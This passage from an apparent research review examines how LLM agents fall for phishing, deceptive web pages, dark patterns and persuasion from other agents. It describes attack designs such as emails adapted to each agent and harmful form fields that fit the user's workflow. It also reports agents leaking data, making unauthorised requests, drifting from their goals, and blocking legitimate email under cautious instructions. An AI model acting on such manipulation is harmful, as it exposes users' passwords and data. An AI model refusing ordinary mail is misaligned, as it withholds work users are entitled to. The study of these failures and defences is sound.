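A phishing email often works by supplying false details that conflict with the real ones, such as a new address for the helpdesk or new bank details for a supplier. If interference tends to make an agent use older entries over newer ones, it could occasionally protect the agent by making it pay the supplier's real account. The same tendency would make it pay the wrong account after a genuine change. Interference is therefore not a reliable defence, but it does mean that a confused agent is not always easier to defraud.

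### Drift over long tasks

During a long task, an agent may gradually abandon its original goal or rules. *Technical Report* (2025), an early study of this goal drift, followed agents over more than 100,000 tokens. All of them drifted to some extent, especially when something in the environment pushed them towards a competing goal.

Newer agents keep to their goals more reliably than older ones, but they can pick up goal drift from other agents. In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), agents ran a simulated hedge fund with instructions to maximise profit. Recent models mostly kept to this goal under pressure, but when they took over from a weaker agent that had already drifted, they often continued to drift the same way. This matters for companies that hand a task from a cheap model to a better one, because the better model may treat earlier mistakes as accepted practice.

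Rules can also lose their effect at different rates. In *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026), agents debugged a simulated website under eight formatting rules. Mistral Large 3 obeyed a ban on bullet points 73% of the time at turn 5 and 33% at turn 16, but always included a required incident number. Two other models showed the same pattern, but Gemma 4 31B followed nearly all the rules throughout. A supervisor who checked only for the incident number would have thought Mistral was following its instructions.

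Gamage considers bans on bullet points a reasonable stand-in for bans on revealing passwords. This is doubtful, because developers train models to protect secrets but not to avoid bullet points. Models can also follow bans more reliably than other rules. *Did You Forget What I Asked?* (Mittal, 2026) tested single requests rather than long conversations and found that models nearly always obeyed bans on certain words but often omitted a required closing phrase. The results may differ because, in a long conversation, a model that has used bullet points can copy them from its own earlier answers, much as the stronger agents copied the weaker one's drift.

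### Standing instructions for email agents

*The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* comes closer to phishing, although it varies the content of the instructions rather than their number. Litvak gave 11 models 2,000 invented emails, half of them phishing, and asked whether to proceed with the link in each. The table shows averages for six sets of instructions. The d′ and c values in the last two columns are approximate because they are calculated from these averages.

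| Instructions | Phishing missed | Legitimate email blocked | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protect the user and err towards caution | 7% | 57% | 1.30 | −0.83 |
| Be productive, but separate safe links from phishing | 30% | 30% | 1.05 | 0 |
| Decide whether to click (minimal) | 43% | 23% | 0.92 | 0.28 |
| Handle colleagues' messages smoothly | 37% | 32% | 0.80 | 0.07 |
| Be helpful and avoid blocking legitimate requests | 40% | 36% | 0.61 | 0.05 |
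| Be efficient and avoid excessive verification | 55% | 26% | 0.52 | 0.38 |

Instructions stressing caution mainly lowered the models' threshold for blocking email. The models caught much more phishing than with the minimal instructions, but also blocked more than half of legitimate email. When instructed to be efficient, they missed more phishing than with the minimal instructions without blocking less legitimate email, so they became worse at telling the two apart.

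The results for the efficiency instructions resemble those of a hurried person, but those instructions were explicitly not to waste time on "excessive verification for normal business communications", so a model that checked less was following them. The instructions about colleagues included a remark that the user's boss was waiting for something important, which is closer to ordinary time pressure. Models given these instructions missed slightly less phishing than models given minimal instructions, though the rest of the wording also differed.

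Individual results varied widely from the averages. Under the cautious instructions, GPT-4o-mini missed less than 1% of phishing but also blocked about 83% of legitimate email. Under the efficient instructions, it missed 97% of phishing. A company could easily write the efficient instructions in good faith, although the paper at one point describes such settings as adversarially optimised.

Telling the models exactly what to check worked better, but only for some emails. When told to compare the sender's domain with the link's, GPT-4o-mini caught 93.7% of phishing emails and blocked only 3.8% of legitimate ones. But it caught only 30% of the phishing emails in which the attacker had used the same domain for both, and it blocked 72% of a separate set of legitimate emails that linked to another company's site, as many real emails do.

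In 98% of the longer explanations Litvak examined for missed matching-domain emails, the models cited the matching domains as evidence that the email was safe. The models had carried out the check, but the attacker had arranged for the email to pass it, so more attention to the instructions would not have helped.

### Do reminders restore checking?

In Lu and colleagues' experiment, a short reminder partly offset the effect of memory load on people. If a long context makes an agent lose track of a safety rule, repeating the rule just before the decision should help in the same way, and should help most when the context is long.

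*A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested almost exactly this. In each of 103 scenarios, a user gave an agent a task with a safety rule, such as backing up a file before deleting it. The user later asked the agent to resume the task, and either repeated the rule or didn't. In the long version, about 6,000 tokens of harmless conversation, on subjects such as Japanese literature, separated the two requests. The table shows how often agents completed the task but broke the rule.

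| Model | Short history, rule repeated | Short history, not repeated | Long history, rule repeated | Long history, not repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 12.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.9% | 1.0% | 1.2% | 9.7% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.9% | 9.7% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 2.5% | 4.1% | 2.5% | 31.1% |

Repeating the rule made little difference after a short history but a large difference after a long one, as the forgetting explanation predicts. Agents rarely skipped the backup when the history was short, which suggests that they weren't taking the user's silence about it as permission. The effect required only 6,000 tokens of text, a tiny part of what these models can accept.

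On Qwen3.5-4B, a general reminder lowered the rate of unsafe completions only from 31.1% to 28.0%, which could be chance. A system that found the relevant rule and repeated it next to the request lowered the rate to 4.3%. The reminder that helped people was fairly general, so the parallel between people and agents is incomplete. A general reminder may be enough for people to recall what they were supposed to look for, while an agent may need the rule itself.

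Mittal's results give only weak support for the idea that a general reminder is enough. Asking three models to do extra work, such as solving maths problems, made them follow a formatting rule less often, by up to about 20 points. A version with a prominent heading and a closing reminder brought compliance to at least 90%, but it also dropped the original writing task, so the models had less to do. In a separate test that added or removed only the closing reminder, the reminder raised compliance by 2 to 6 points on average and lowered it in some conditions. Those conditions had only 10 prompts each, so the individual results are unreliable.

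Two other studies offer general support for reminders. Gamage reports that repeating the rules before compliance breaks down restores it. In *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), explicit safety warnings made most models take fewer unsafe actions, but the benefit varied by model and type of risk.

### More checking or more suspicion?

As with people, a reminder might only make the agent flag more emails, both phishing and legitimate, which would change its response bias but not its sensitivity. Litvak's cautious instructions largely had this effect, and a company that repeated them beside every email might simply lose more legitimate mail.

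Shen and colleagues' results are harder to explain as reluctance to act. Repeating the rule after a long history raised the share of tasks that GPT-5.5 completed safely from 76% to 89%. An agent that had only become reluctant to act would have completed fewer. But a rule applied in every scenario, so an agent that backed up every file it touched would have scored perfectly. The experiment therefore can't show whether reminders cause unnecessary precautions.

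*Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents* (2026) reports that, after a one-line defensive reminder, an agent running Qwen3-14B still used a tool in all 32 harmless cases and chose the same function as before in 94% of them. This is good evidence against a large rise in refusals, though with only 32 cases the true refusal rate could still be as high as about 9%.

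Litvak also tested security wording beside the email, where a reminder would go. The table shows the share of phishing that two models caught for each placement of that wording.

| Model | Nowhere | Beside the email only | In the standing instructions only | In both places |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 52.8% | 67.4% | 98.5% | 85.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45.1% | 71.1% | 97.8% | 93.1% |

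Security wording beside the email raised detection when the standing instructions were neutral, but lowered it when they already stressed security. Litvak doesn't report false alarms for this test, so the drop could mean that the second warning made the models worse at recognising phishing, or that it made them block less email of every kind, including legitimate email.

None of these experiments varied how full the context was while an agent judged whether a message was phishing. Litvak's models saw each email on its own, and nobody tried to deceive Shen and colleagues' agents. A long context may also affect how well an agent detects phishing less than how well it follows a user's own rules. The instruction to back up a file exists only in the conversation, whereas a model has learned from its training that a helpdesk shouldn't ask for a password. A long history could still make the agent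 less likely to apply that knowledge.

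## How agents respond to deceptive messages

If agents recognise phishing from what they learned in training, they should do best on the kinds of phishing in their training text. Results from the AgentPhishing benchmark fit this idea. Tan and colleagues gave six email agents phishing emails from public collections, several of which date from 2005 to 2008. Every agent caught all of these emails and complied with none.

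That perfect score is weak evidence about how agents would handle new emails. Several of the collections are mostly ordinary spam, which an agent can archive without suspecting deception, and the models may have seen the messages in training. The researchers therefore also tested each agent on newly written emails, before and after adapting the emails to that agent's weaknesses.

| Agent's model | Caught, before adapting | Caught, after adapting | Complied, before adapting | Complied, after adapting |
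|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 92% | 0% | 8% | 83% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 75% | 17% | 8% | 58% |
| Grok 4.20 | 83% | 17% | 0% | 25% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 45% | 0% | 9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Agents that missed a phishing email did not always comply with it. Grok 4.20 missed 10 of its 12 adapted emails but complied with only 3. In most of the other cases, it must have replied or followed up without giving anything away.

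The results on adapted emails probably make the four weaker agents look worse than they are. Each result comes from whichever of 25 rounds fooled the agent most, and a round had only 11 or 12 phishing emails, so chance would have raised the miss rate in that round. Claude Sonnet 5's result is more reliable because it also caught every phishing email adapted to the other five agents, about 70 emails in all. Its true miss rate on emails like these is probably below about 4%.

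### Nine further agents

The researchers then tested nine agents that had not been used to adapt the emails. The table shows the results for one set of 20 emails, which were based on what had worked against the first six agents. The counts were calculated from the rates in the paper.

| Agent's model | Phishing caught (of 11) | Complied (of 11) | Phishing reported (of 11) | Legitimate email reported (of 9) |
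|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 11 | 0 | 11 | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 11 | 0 | 10 | 4 |
| Grok 4.6 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11 | 1 | 11 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11 | 0 | 9 | 2 |
| GPT-5 mini | 1 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 1 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Qwen-Turbo | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen-Max | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

Four of the nine agents caught less than 10% of the phishing emails and complied with more than 45%. Because the set was small, this means each caught at most one email and complied with at least five. Even so, the gap between these four and the rest is far too wide to be chance. Some of the four run small or older models, but Claude Haiku 4.5 is also small and did well.

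The scoring counts archiving or ignoring an email as flagging it, so the five strong agents were also recorded as flagging seven to nine of the nine legitimate emails. This is weak evidence that they confused legitimate emails with phishing, because archiving a routine project update is sensible. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite set aside seven legitimate emails and only one phishing email, probably because the phishing emails asked for something and the legitimate ones did not.

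Explicit reports are a better sign of suspicion. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.6 both reported all 11 phishing emails, but GPT-5.6 also reported five legitimate ones. With the usual correction for perfect scores, Haiku has a d′ of about 2.9 and a c of about −0.2, while GPT-5.6 has a d′ of about 1.6 and a c of about −0.9. GPT-5.6 therefore seems to have a much stronger bias toward calling an email phishing, although changing one or two answers would shift these values considerably.

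### Urgency and work already under way

Tan and colleagues analysed 180 cases in which one of the first six agents handled a phishing email, to find out which persuasive features were associated with failure. A language model rated the emails for features such as urgency and friendliness. The researchers then calculated φ, a correlation between two yes-or-no measures that ranges from −1 to 1.

Agents missed fewer of the emails that used urgency or scarcity (φ = −0.198) and complied with fewer of them (φ = −0.146). They missed more of the emails that presented a request as part of work already under way (φ = 0.241) and complied with more of them (φ = 0.139). A friendly tone was also associated with more misses (φ = 0.191) but had almost no relation to compliance.

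The direction of the associations fits the warning-sign explanation, but they are weak. Urgency accounts for only about 4% of the variation in misses, and agents complied in 21 of the 180 cases. The analysis also pools agents that received different emails. If the emails adapted to Claude Sonnet 5 happened to contain more urgency, urgency would seem to protect agents even if it had no effect on any of them.

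Better evidence comes from the test in which the researchers replaced appeals to existing work with authority and urgency. With those appeals removed, adding authority and urgency raised the number of emails GPT-5.4 caught from 7 of 12 to all 12. That gain is unlikely to be chance (p is about 0.04), so authority, urgency or the combination probably acted as a warning. Gemini 3.5 Flash caught only one more email. However, each version used new emails, which may have differed in other ways too.

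This test can't show whether agents would also flag genuine urgent requests, because the researchers kept urgency out of any legitimate email that asked for something.

In these tests, the researchers scored only the action each agent chose and the reply it drafted, so no agent actually sent a password or opened a link. The agents saw one message at a time and had no way to look up a sender or ask the user. An agent might do better with access to the company directory, and worse if it also had a bid to finish and a context full of other material.

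### Deceptive web pages

In *When Bots Take the Bait*, Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested agents on web pages instead of emails. They built 500 tasks, such as completing a survey or applying for a job, in which the page also tried to make the agent disclose data, download a file or grant an unnecessary permission. They call such attacks AgentBait. They ran the tasks with GPT-4o on five open-source frameworks that let a model operate a browser. The attacks succeeded 67.5% of the time on average.

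On average, urgency was the least successful of five types of persuasion, and the most successful was workflow fit, where the page presented the harmful step as part of the user's task.

| Framework | Urgency | Workflow fit |
|---|---|---|
| Browser Use | 83% | 73% |
| LiteWebAgent | 74% | 79% |
| Agent-E | 58% | 76% |
| SeeAct | 55% | 75% |
| Skyvern-AI | 43% | 77% |
| Average | 62.6% | 76.0% |

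Messages that fit the agent's workflow succeeded about equally often in every framework, while the success rate of urgent messages varied by 40 percentage points. Each rate comes from 100 tasks, so chance can't explain a gap that large. The model was the same throughout, so the cause must lie in the frameworks, perhaps in their standing instructions or in how they present a page to the model. Urgency was the most successful type of message in Browser Use. A study's conclusions about urgency could therefore depend heavily on which framework it tested.

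The low success rate for urgency doesn't show that urgency made agents safer, because the study didn't test the same pages without it. GPT-4o is now an old model, so the differences between conditions are more informative than the success rates.

Attacks also succeeded more often when the harmful action seemed consistent with the user's instructions (about 74% of the time) than when it went against them (about 54%). Sometimes the agent's context contained information that exposed the deception, such as a note that an account was in good standing when the page claimed it was frozen. This lowered the success rate by only 2 to 3 points, so the agents rarely used that information.

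Appeals to authority made attacks more successful in one study. When Wu and colleagues removed words such as "official" and "government" from pages that impersonated a trusted organisation, the attacks' success rate fell by 14.3% on average. In AgentPhishing, however, agents missed slightly fewer of the emails that used authority than of other emails.

### The course registration experiment

Wu and colleagues also tested workflow fit on its own. They had the agent register for a course using a form that ended with a harmful request, and they varied only the line introducing that request.

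| Introductory line | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Part of registering for this course | 78.4% |
| Optional | 65.0% |
| No line | 55.0% |
| Part of registering for a different course | 48.4% |

The lines about the right and wrong courses contained the same demand, so the 30-point gap between them is good evidence that fit matters in itself. Judging by the percentages, there were probably 12 runs per framework, or 60 for each line. With so few runs, the 7-point difference between the wrong course and no line could easily be chance.

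Even without persuasion, the agents complied with the request more than half the time. Much of their susceptibility therefore came from filling in whatever the form contained, and a matching story increased it. People are also more likely to click when a story fits their work, which the NIST Phish Scale calls premise alignment. But a person may abandon a form out of annoyance at an odd final question, which an agent is unlikely to do.

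### Persuasion by the user

Meincke and colleagues found that scarcity, which resembles urgency, made models more compliant. Across 126,000 conversations, they asked Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash for help making regulated drugs. Half the requests used one of seven persuasion principles, and the other half used matched wording without one. All three models reasoned before answering.

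| Principle | Compliance without it | Compliance with it |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment | 47% | 83% |
| Unity (a shared identity) | 23% | 45% |
| Social proof | 57% | 76% |
| Authority | 25% | 35% |
| Scarcity | 54% | 63% |
| All seven principles | 35.3% | 51.3% |

With 18,000 conversations for each principle, the results are unlikely to be due to chance, but they may depend on how the requests were worded. Compliance with the matched requests, which contained no deliberate persuasion, ranged from 19% to 57%, a wider spread than the effect of any single principle. A different way of expressing scarcity could easily have had a larger or smaller effect. Meincke and colleagues warn against using the results to rank the principles.

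The commitment result also has a simpler possible explanation than a drive to be consistent, which is that the model continued a pattern in its context. It had already answered an easier request in that condition, so the context contained an example of its own compliance. Models in long conversations similarly copy formatting mistakes from their earlier answers.

These findings don't contradict AgentPhishing, because here the persuasion came from the user. A model should normally do what its user asks, so it has to weigh being helpful against the harm the request could do. A user's hurry may be a reason to help quickly, as with the noon deadline for the bid. An agent that works for someone else has no such duty to the sender of an email, so it should treat the sender's hurry mainly as evidence about the sender.

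Meincke and colleagues' test also does not measure whether models detect deception. The request is openly objectionable, so a model that complies has not mistaken it for a harmless one. The same model could become more compliant when its user is in a hurry but more suspicious when a stranger is in a hurry. This difference would protect the model only while it could tell the stranger's words from the user's, and prompt injection shows that models do this imperfectly.

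### Commitment in messages from another agent

Boots (2026), in *Agent-to-Agent Synthetic Social Engineering on the Web*, tested a third party's appeal to commitment. An agent running Qwen3-4B, a small model, first agreed to a limited job, then prepared a factual brief with help from other agents. Another agent then proposed releasing the brief, which the user had not approved.

The agent requested an unauthorised action in 26 of 60 cases when it received the proposal alone, and in 58 of 60 when the other agent also invoked the earlier agreement. Adding this appeal led to the unauthorised request in 32 of the 60 matched pairs and prevented it in none. The facts in the brief stayed correct throughout, so the appeal changed the agent's requests but not its factual reporting.

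It is less clear whether the agreement created anything like a sense of obligation. Without an earlier agreement, the agent made unauthorised requests in all 60 comparison cases. The agreement specified what the agent would and would not do, so it may have restrained the agent until the appeal reinterpreted it. Boots cautions that the comparison also changed other parts of the conversation.

Claiming authority had no effect in the same study. Without approval, the agent made unauthorised requests in every case even when nobody claimed authority, so the test could not have detected an increase. The agent never accepted an unsupported fact in either condition.

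### Checking actions before they happen

Because GPT-4o had often ignored evidence in its context, Wu and colleagues added a separate check that compares each risky action with that evidence. At the start of a task, the check extracts relevant facts from the agent's instructions, such as a recipient's real address, and identifies which actions and kinds of personal data the task requires. Before the agent clicks or submits anything risky, a language model checks whether the page contradicts those facts and whether the action goes beyond the task. If either is true, the software blocks the action.

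The check reduced the success rate of attacks by a relative 78.1%. In a sample of 100 tasks, about 17% of attacks still succeeded, ranging from 9% in SeeAct to 26% in Browser Use. Agents with the check completed 79.0% of ordinary web tasks, compared with 81.7% without it, and took 7.7% longer. General safety instructions in the agent's prompt were the least effective defence in the comparison. AGrail, an earlier system that also checks actions, reduced attack success by 63.9% but lowered the completion rate to 72.4%.

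The choice of model for the check made little difference. Across seven models, from the small Qwen3-8B to GPT-5, between 16.6% and 18.2% of attacks still succeeded. The benefit apparently came from having a separate judge. That judge reads a short extract and has no task of its own to finish, so its success fits both the resource-limit and the goal-conflict explanations.

The test favoured this defence because Wu and colleagues designed every attack to contradict either the facts or the user's goal, which are exactly the contradictions the check looks for. A fake engineer's request for an API token might contradict neither if sharing tokens is part of the job. The check also failed when the user's instructions were vague. If the instruction was only to complete a form, the check could accept a malicious field as part of the form.

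Boots found a similar benefit from checking evidence and permission. With these checks, the rate of unauthorised requests under attack was 15%, compared with 76% when the agent saw only where each report had come from. Showing origins alone was harmful, since the rate was 47.5% when the agent did not see them. The agent may have trusted a request because its source was traceable, even though the source had no right to make it. In Litvak's study, email agents similarly misplaced their trust when domains matched.

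As a stricter safeguard, Boots placed a gate between the agent and its tools that allowed only actions the user had approved, regardless of the model's judgement. In a follow-up study, *Networked Synthetic Social Engineering on the Web* (Boots, 2026), agents kept making unapproved requests, and the gate blocked all of them. The gate works only if someone has specified in advance what the agent may do. It can stop an agent from releasing a document, but an agent with general permission to answer email could still send a password in a reply.

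### People and agents on manipulative websites

Few studies have given people and agents the same phishing emails, but several have compared how they respond to dark patterns, which are interface designs that steer users into choices they didn't intend, such as a pre-ticked box for paid insurance. Unlike phishing emails, dark patterns are part of the website itself, but they can exploit urgency and inattention in similar ways.

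In *DECEPTICON*, Cuvin, Zhu and Yang (2025) tested six agents on 600 generated web tasks, each with one dark pattern. The dark patterns steered the agents in 60% to 79% of tasks and people in 31%. Those that used urgency, such as countdown timers and claims of limited stock, steered agents in 50% to 88% of tasks and people in 23%. This is the clearest evidence against the idea that urgency generally makes agents more cautious.

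Guo, Wolfe and colleagues (2025), in *SusBench*, found almost no difference between people and agents in how often they avoided dark patterns. The researchers inserted these designs into 55 real consumer websites and asked 29 people to shop normally. People avoided 67.5% of the designs, and five agents avoided 62% to 68%. The two studies therefore found similar results for people but different results for agents.

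Part of the reason may be how Cuvin and colleagues built their tasks. They used an agent's attempts to make the designs harder, which would disadvantage agents more than people. But they also tested 100 dark patterns from real websites, and these still steered agents in 55% to 71% of tasks and people in 33%.

The action needed to resist a deceptive message probably matters more. False claims of popularity steered agents in 60% to 94% of Cuvin and colleagues' tasks, but agents avoided them about 93% of the time in SusBench. In the SusBench example, resisting means declining an unrelated free trial, which is easy for an agent focused on finishing its task. Cuvin and colleagues describe popularity and urgency claims as biasing a choice. If the agent has to choose a product anyway, such a claim looks like useful information. The deception works better when it fits the task, as it did on Wu and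 colleagues' pages.

In *DECEPTICON*, Cuvin and colleagues also report that dark patterns became more effective as models got larger and reasoned more, whereas extra reasoning usually helped models resist prompt injection. The trend was not uniform, since dark patterns steered GPT-5 in 71% of the generated tasks and the older GPT-4o in 79%. If a model accepts a false claim as fact, more reasoning may lead it to the choice the designer wanted.

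Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, tested 16 dark patterns on six agents and 22 people. Only one task used urgency, and all the agents and people resisted it. The agents' written reasoning rarely mentioned manipulation. In a task with emotionally loaded wording, for instance, GPT-4o avoided the manipulation by choosing the first reasonably priced item. An agent can therefore resist pressure by ignoring it, without having learned to treat it as a sign of fraud.

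Claude 3.7 and DeepSeek V3 both noted that a box for sharing the user's information was already ticked, but left it ticked. Tang and colleagues attribute this to agents putting the task before the user's protection. But one of the two wrote that it didn't need to interact with the box because it was already ticked, which reads more like a failure to see any risk than a decision to accept one.

### People supervising agents

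Developers often rely on a person to catch an agent's mistakes. In Tang and colleagues' study, each participant did eight tasks alone and supervised OpenAI's agent Operator on eight others. Participants watched recordings of Operator at work and could pause or skip a task if they disagreed with its actions.

Supervised runs usually had better outcomes. The text reports an improvement on 14 of the 16 designs, but the results table shows 10 improvements, 4 ties and 2 declines. Only about 11 people saw each design in each condition, so many of the differences on individual designs could be due to chance.

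Operator may have contributed more to this success than its supervisors did. In the earlier test without supervision, it avoided 11 of the designs and stopped to ask the user about the other 5, as its developer had trained or instructed it to do with sensitive actions.

| Designs | People working alone | People supervising Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 11 that Operator avoided by itself | 90% avoided | 98% avoided |
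| 5 on which Operator stopped to ask | 33% avoided | 54% avoided |

If the recordings matched those earlier runs, the 5 designs on which Operator stopped to ask are the real test of supervision, because the person then had to decide. Supervisors did better than people working alone, but they still failed to avoid nearly half of the manipulations. One design falsely implied that the user had to register, and only 25% of supervisors avoided it, compared with 40% of people working alone.

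People also noticed manipulation less often when they supervised Operator. They reported none in 66% of supervised tasks, compared with 59% of the tasks they did alone. Some narrowed their attention, as busy email readers can, and looked only at the item Operator had selected, so they never saw the alternatives.

A human supervisor helps less if people and agents have the same weaknesses. Suppose an agent misses 10% of deceptions and its supervisor would miss 30%. If their mistakes were unrelated, only 3% would get past both. But if the supervisor also missed 80% of the deceptions that fool the agent, 8% would get through. SusBench suggests that the overlap is considerable, because people and agents both did worst on hidden information, preselected options and confusing wording.

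None of these supervisors was busy with anything else. Eight described switching between Operator's written plan and its actions, and often missing changes on the screen. Tang and colleagues did not vary the workload, so it is still an open question whether a busy supervisor misses more.

Experiments on people give good reason to expect that relying on a person to approve an agent's actions would bring back the errors people make when they are distracted or when threats are rare. People delegate email so that they can do other work, so an agent's request for approval will often interrupt another task. In Jenkins and colleagues' experiment, holding a code in mind roughly tripled people's errors on security warnings. Most approval requests will also be harmless, and people tend to overlook rare threats.

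The agent could reduce the problem by waiting for a natural pause in the supervisor's work, as Jenkins and colleagues' results suggest. Most emails can wait that long, but a bid due at noon may not be able to, and an attacker can make any email look just as urgent.

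## Experiments that would separate the explanations

Researchers have mostly tested the effects of deadlines, short reasoning budgets and crowded contexts in tasks without deception. The study proposed here would test them on an agent that receives phishing emails. Its predictions are untested.

### A proposed study of an email agent

The agent again has to submit a bid through a government website. It can read, answer and report emails, search the company directory and contact the real helpdesk. During the task, it receives an email with a request, which is phishing in half the runs and similar but legitimate in the other half. The phishing version might come from an outside address and ask for the website password, while the legitimate one comes from a colleague and asks for the bid's reference number.

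The website works, and the directory and helpdesk respond immediately, so the agent can always finish its task within the rules, unlike the agents in PropensityBench. The researcher varies five factors independently.

| Factor | Less pressure | More pressure |
|---|---|---|
| User's deadline | Friday of next week | Noon today, and it is 11:40 |
| Wording of the email | Calm | Demands a reply within ten minutes |
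| Reasoning budget | 8,000 tokens | 300 tokens, without telling the agent |
| Irrelevant context | None | 30,000 tokens of old, harmless correspondence |
| Workflow fit | The email concerns other work | The email concerns the current task |

Legitimate emails need urgent versions too. AgentPhishing had none for legitimate emails that made a request. To vary workflow fit without rewriting any emails, the researcher can have half of them concern the bid and half a business trip, then switch the agent's task from one to the other.

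The clock in the task should advance by the same amount at each step, however much the agent writes. In a navigation game that Wang and colleagues built, longer reasoning used up more of a bomb's countdown, so the game can't separate the effect of having a deadline from the effect of losing time to reasoning. Every tool result should also show the current time, in case the agent loses track of it, but without any instruction to hurry, which the agent might simply obey. In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (2026), negotiating agents closed more deals when each turn included a reminder to "act with urgency" than when it included a countdown.

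Five factors with two settings each make 32 combinations, and a full factorial design tests all of them. *On the variability of generative artificial intelligence methods in conceptual modeling* applies such designs to prompts for language models and explains that they reveal interactions that researchers miss when they vary one factor at a time. For example, a short reasoning budget might do harm only when the email fits the task. The design is also efficient because every run provides data on every factor. Half of all runs have the noon deadline, with the other factors balanced across both halves, so all the runs help measure the deadline's effect.

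The study would count an email as detected only if the agent reports it as suspicious, and would record archiving separately. A false alarm is a report of a legitimate email. Compliance means the agent carries out the phishing email's request, such as sending the password.

Researchers can also copy an agent in the middle of its task, which is impossible with a person. Just after the agent opens the email, they save its context and continue from it twice. One copy continues the task, and the other must first say whether the email is phishing. If the second copy answers wrongly, the agent probably could not recognise the fraud under those conditions. If it answers correctly but the first copy complies with the email, the agent could have recognised the fraud, and either didn't check or went ahead anyway. The question itself acts as a warning, so a correct answer shows only that the agent can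 recognise the fraud when asked.

### Predictions for each change

Each cell gives the predicted change in detection, false alarms and compliance, in that order. An equals sign means no change, and a question mark means no firm prediction.

| Change | Resource limit | Learned response | Goal conflict | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user's deadline moves to noon | No change | ↓ / ? / ↑ | No change | No change |
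| The email becomes urgent | No change | ↓ / ? / ↑ | No change | ↑ / ↑ / ↓ |
| The reasoning budget shrinks, unannounced | ↓ / ↑ / ↑ | No change | No change | No change |
| Irrelevant text fills the context | ↓ / ↑ / ↑ | No change | No change | No change |
| The email fits the task | ↓ / ↓ / ↑ | ↓ / ↓ / ↑ | No change | No change |
| The safe route closes before the deadline (separate experiment) | No change | No change | = / = / ↑ | No change |

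The first two rows assume that the agent's reasoning stays the same length. If the deadline or the urgent wording shortens the reasoning, the resource-limit explanation predicts some harm in those rows too.

The prediction for false alarms is the least certain one in the resource-limit column. An agent that can't check an email may guess, which raises false alarms, or trust everything it hasn't checked, which lowers them. Sensitivity (d′) should fall in both cases. There are question marks under learned response because human experiments with deadlines found lower sensitivity but mostly did not report which way response bias moved.

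Workflow fit can help separate the first two explanations if the experiment also varies the reasoning budget. Varying fit alone is not enough, because a fraud that fits the task is harder to spot and people also tend to trust relevant requests. An agent may need only a sentence of reasoning to recognise an out-of-place request, but it has to look up the sender of a plausible one. The resource-limit explanation therefore predicts that a small reasoning budget does the most harm when the email fits the task.

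### A stated deadline and a hidden cut

The most informative experiment would compare a noon deadline and the full reasoning budget with a distant deadline and a budget that the researcher has secretly cut. If only the noon deadline makes the agent more susceptible to phishing, the agent is probably reacting to the text, as the learned-response explanation predicts. If only the smaller budget does, the agent needed the computation.

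In *Budget Internalization*, Zavidnyi, Kovrigin and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison outside phishing. They tested a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, on competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions. In one condition, they told the model its budget was 4,000 tokens but let it write up to 64,000.

| Condition | Mathematics | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Room for about 64,000 tokens | 76% correct | 78% correct |
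| Same room, but told of a 4,000-token budget | 76% | Not tested |
| Real cap of about 4,000 tokens | 0.6% | 4% |
| Same cap, then made to answer | 9% | 60% |

The false statement about the budget shortened the model's average response from 27,300 tokens to 23,400 but didn't change its accuracy. The real cap reduced accuracy sharply, though much of the drop came from answers the model never finished. On the science questions, accuracy fell 74 points under the cap, and the model recovered 56 of them when the researchers ended its reasoning and prompted it for an answer.

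This matters even more for an email agent. A plain token cap could make it look safer, because an agent that runs out of tokens never sends the password. When the budget runs out, the researcher should insert only the marker that ends the reasoning, with no remark about time, and then require the agent to choose an action.

Asking the agent to be brief is a poor substitute for enforcing a token limit. According to *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), Qwen3-8B used 433 tokens when asked to stay under 256, and only 735 when allowed 1,024. Researchers also can't learn the limit's effect by comparing runs that finished with runs that didn't. In *The Coupling Tax* (2026), a model limited to 512 tokens correctly answered 99.0% of the school mathematics problems it finished and 31.8% of those it didn't, but the unfinished problems were probably harder to begin with.

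If the deadline raises compliance, it may still do so by shortening the agent's written reasoning. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) distinguishes two routes from a prompt to an answer, one through the written reasoning and one that bypasses it. To separate them, a researcher can have the agent reason about the email with a distant deadline. The researcher then puts that reasoning into a copy of the context with the noon deadline, and the agent chooses only the action. If the noon deadline still raises compliance, shorter reasoning can't be the whole cause.

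The opposite swap puts hurried reasoning into an unhurried context to test whether the shorter reasoning does harm by itself. The researcher would first have to remove any sentences that mention the deadline. The result would also apply only to agents in this artificial position, since agents don't normally act on reasoning from another context.

### Switching on goal conflict

In the main study, an agent that recognises the risk has little reason to comply, because refusing doesn't endanger the bid. A smaller second experiment would give it a reason. The website locks the account in every run, and the phishing email offers to unlock it in return for the password. The real helpdesk can unlock it either immediately or at 2 p.m., and the bid is due at either noon or 5 p.m.

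| | Helpdesk can help immediately | Helpdesk can help at 2 p.m. |
|---|---|---|
| Bid due at 5 p.m. | The agent can wait | The agent can wait |
| Bid due at noon | The agent can wait | Refusing makes the bid late |

If goal conflict is the explanation, compliance should rise only in the bottom right cell, and the copy of the agent that judges the email should recognise it as phishing as often there as in the other cells. If the agent has instead learned to respond to deadlines, compliance should rise in both cells of the bottom row. The cells differ by only a few words, so checking is almost equally demanding in all of them.

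A rise in the bottom right cell would show that the agent becomes less cautious when caution has a downside, but not that it deliberately weighs that downside. It may, for instance, have learned during training that a late task counts as a failure.

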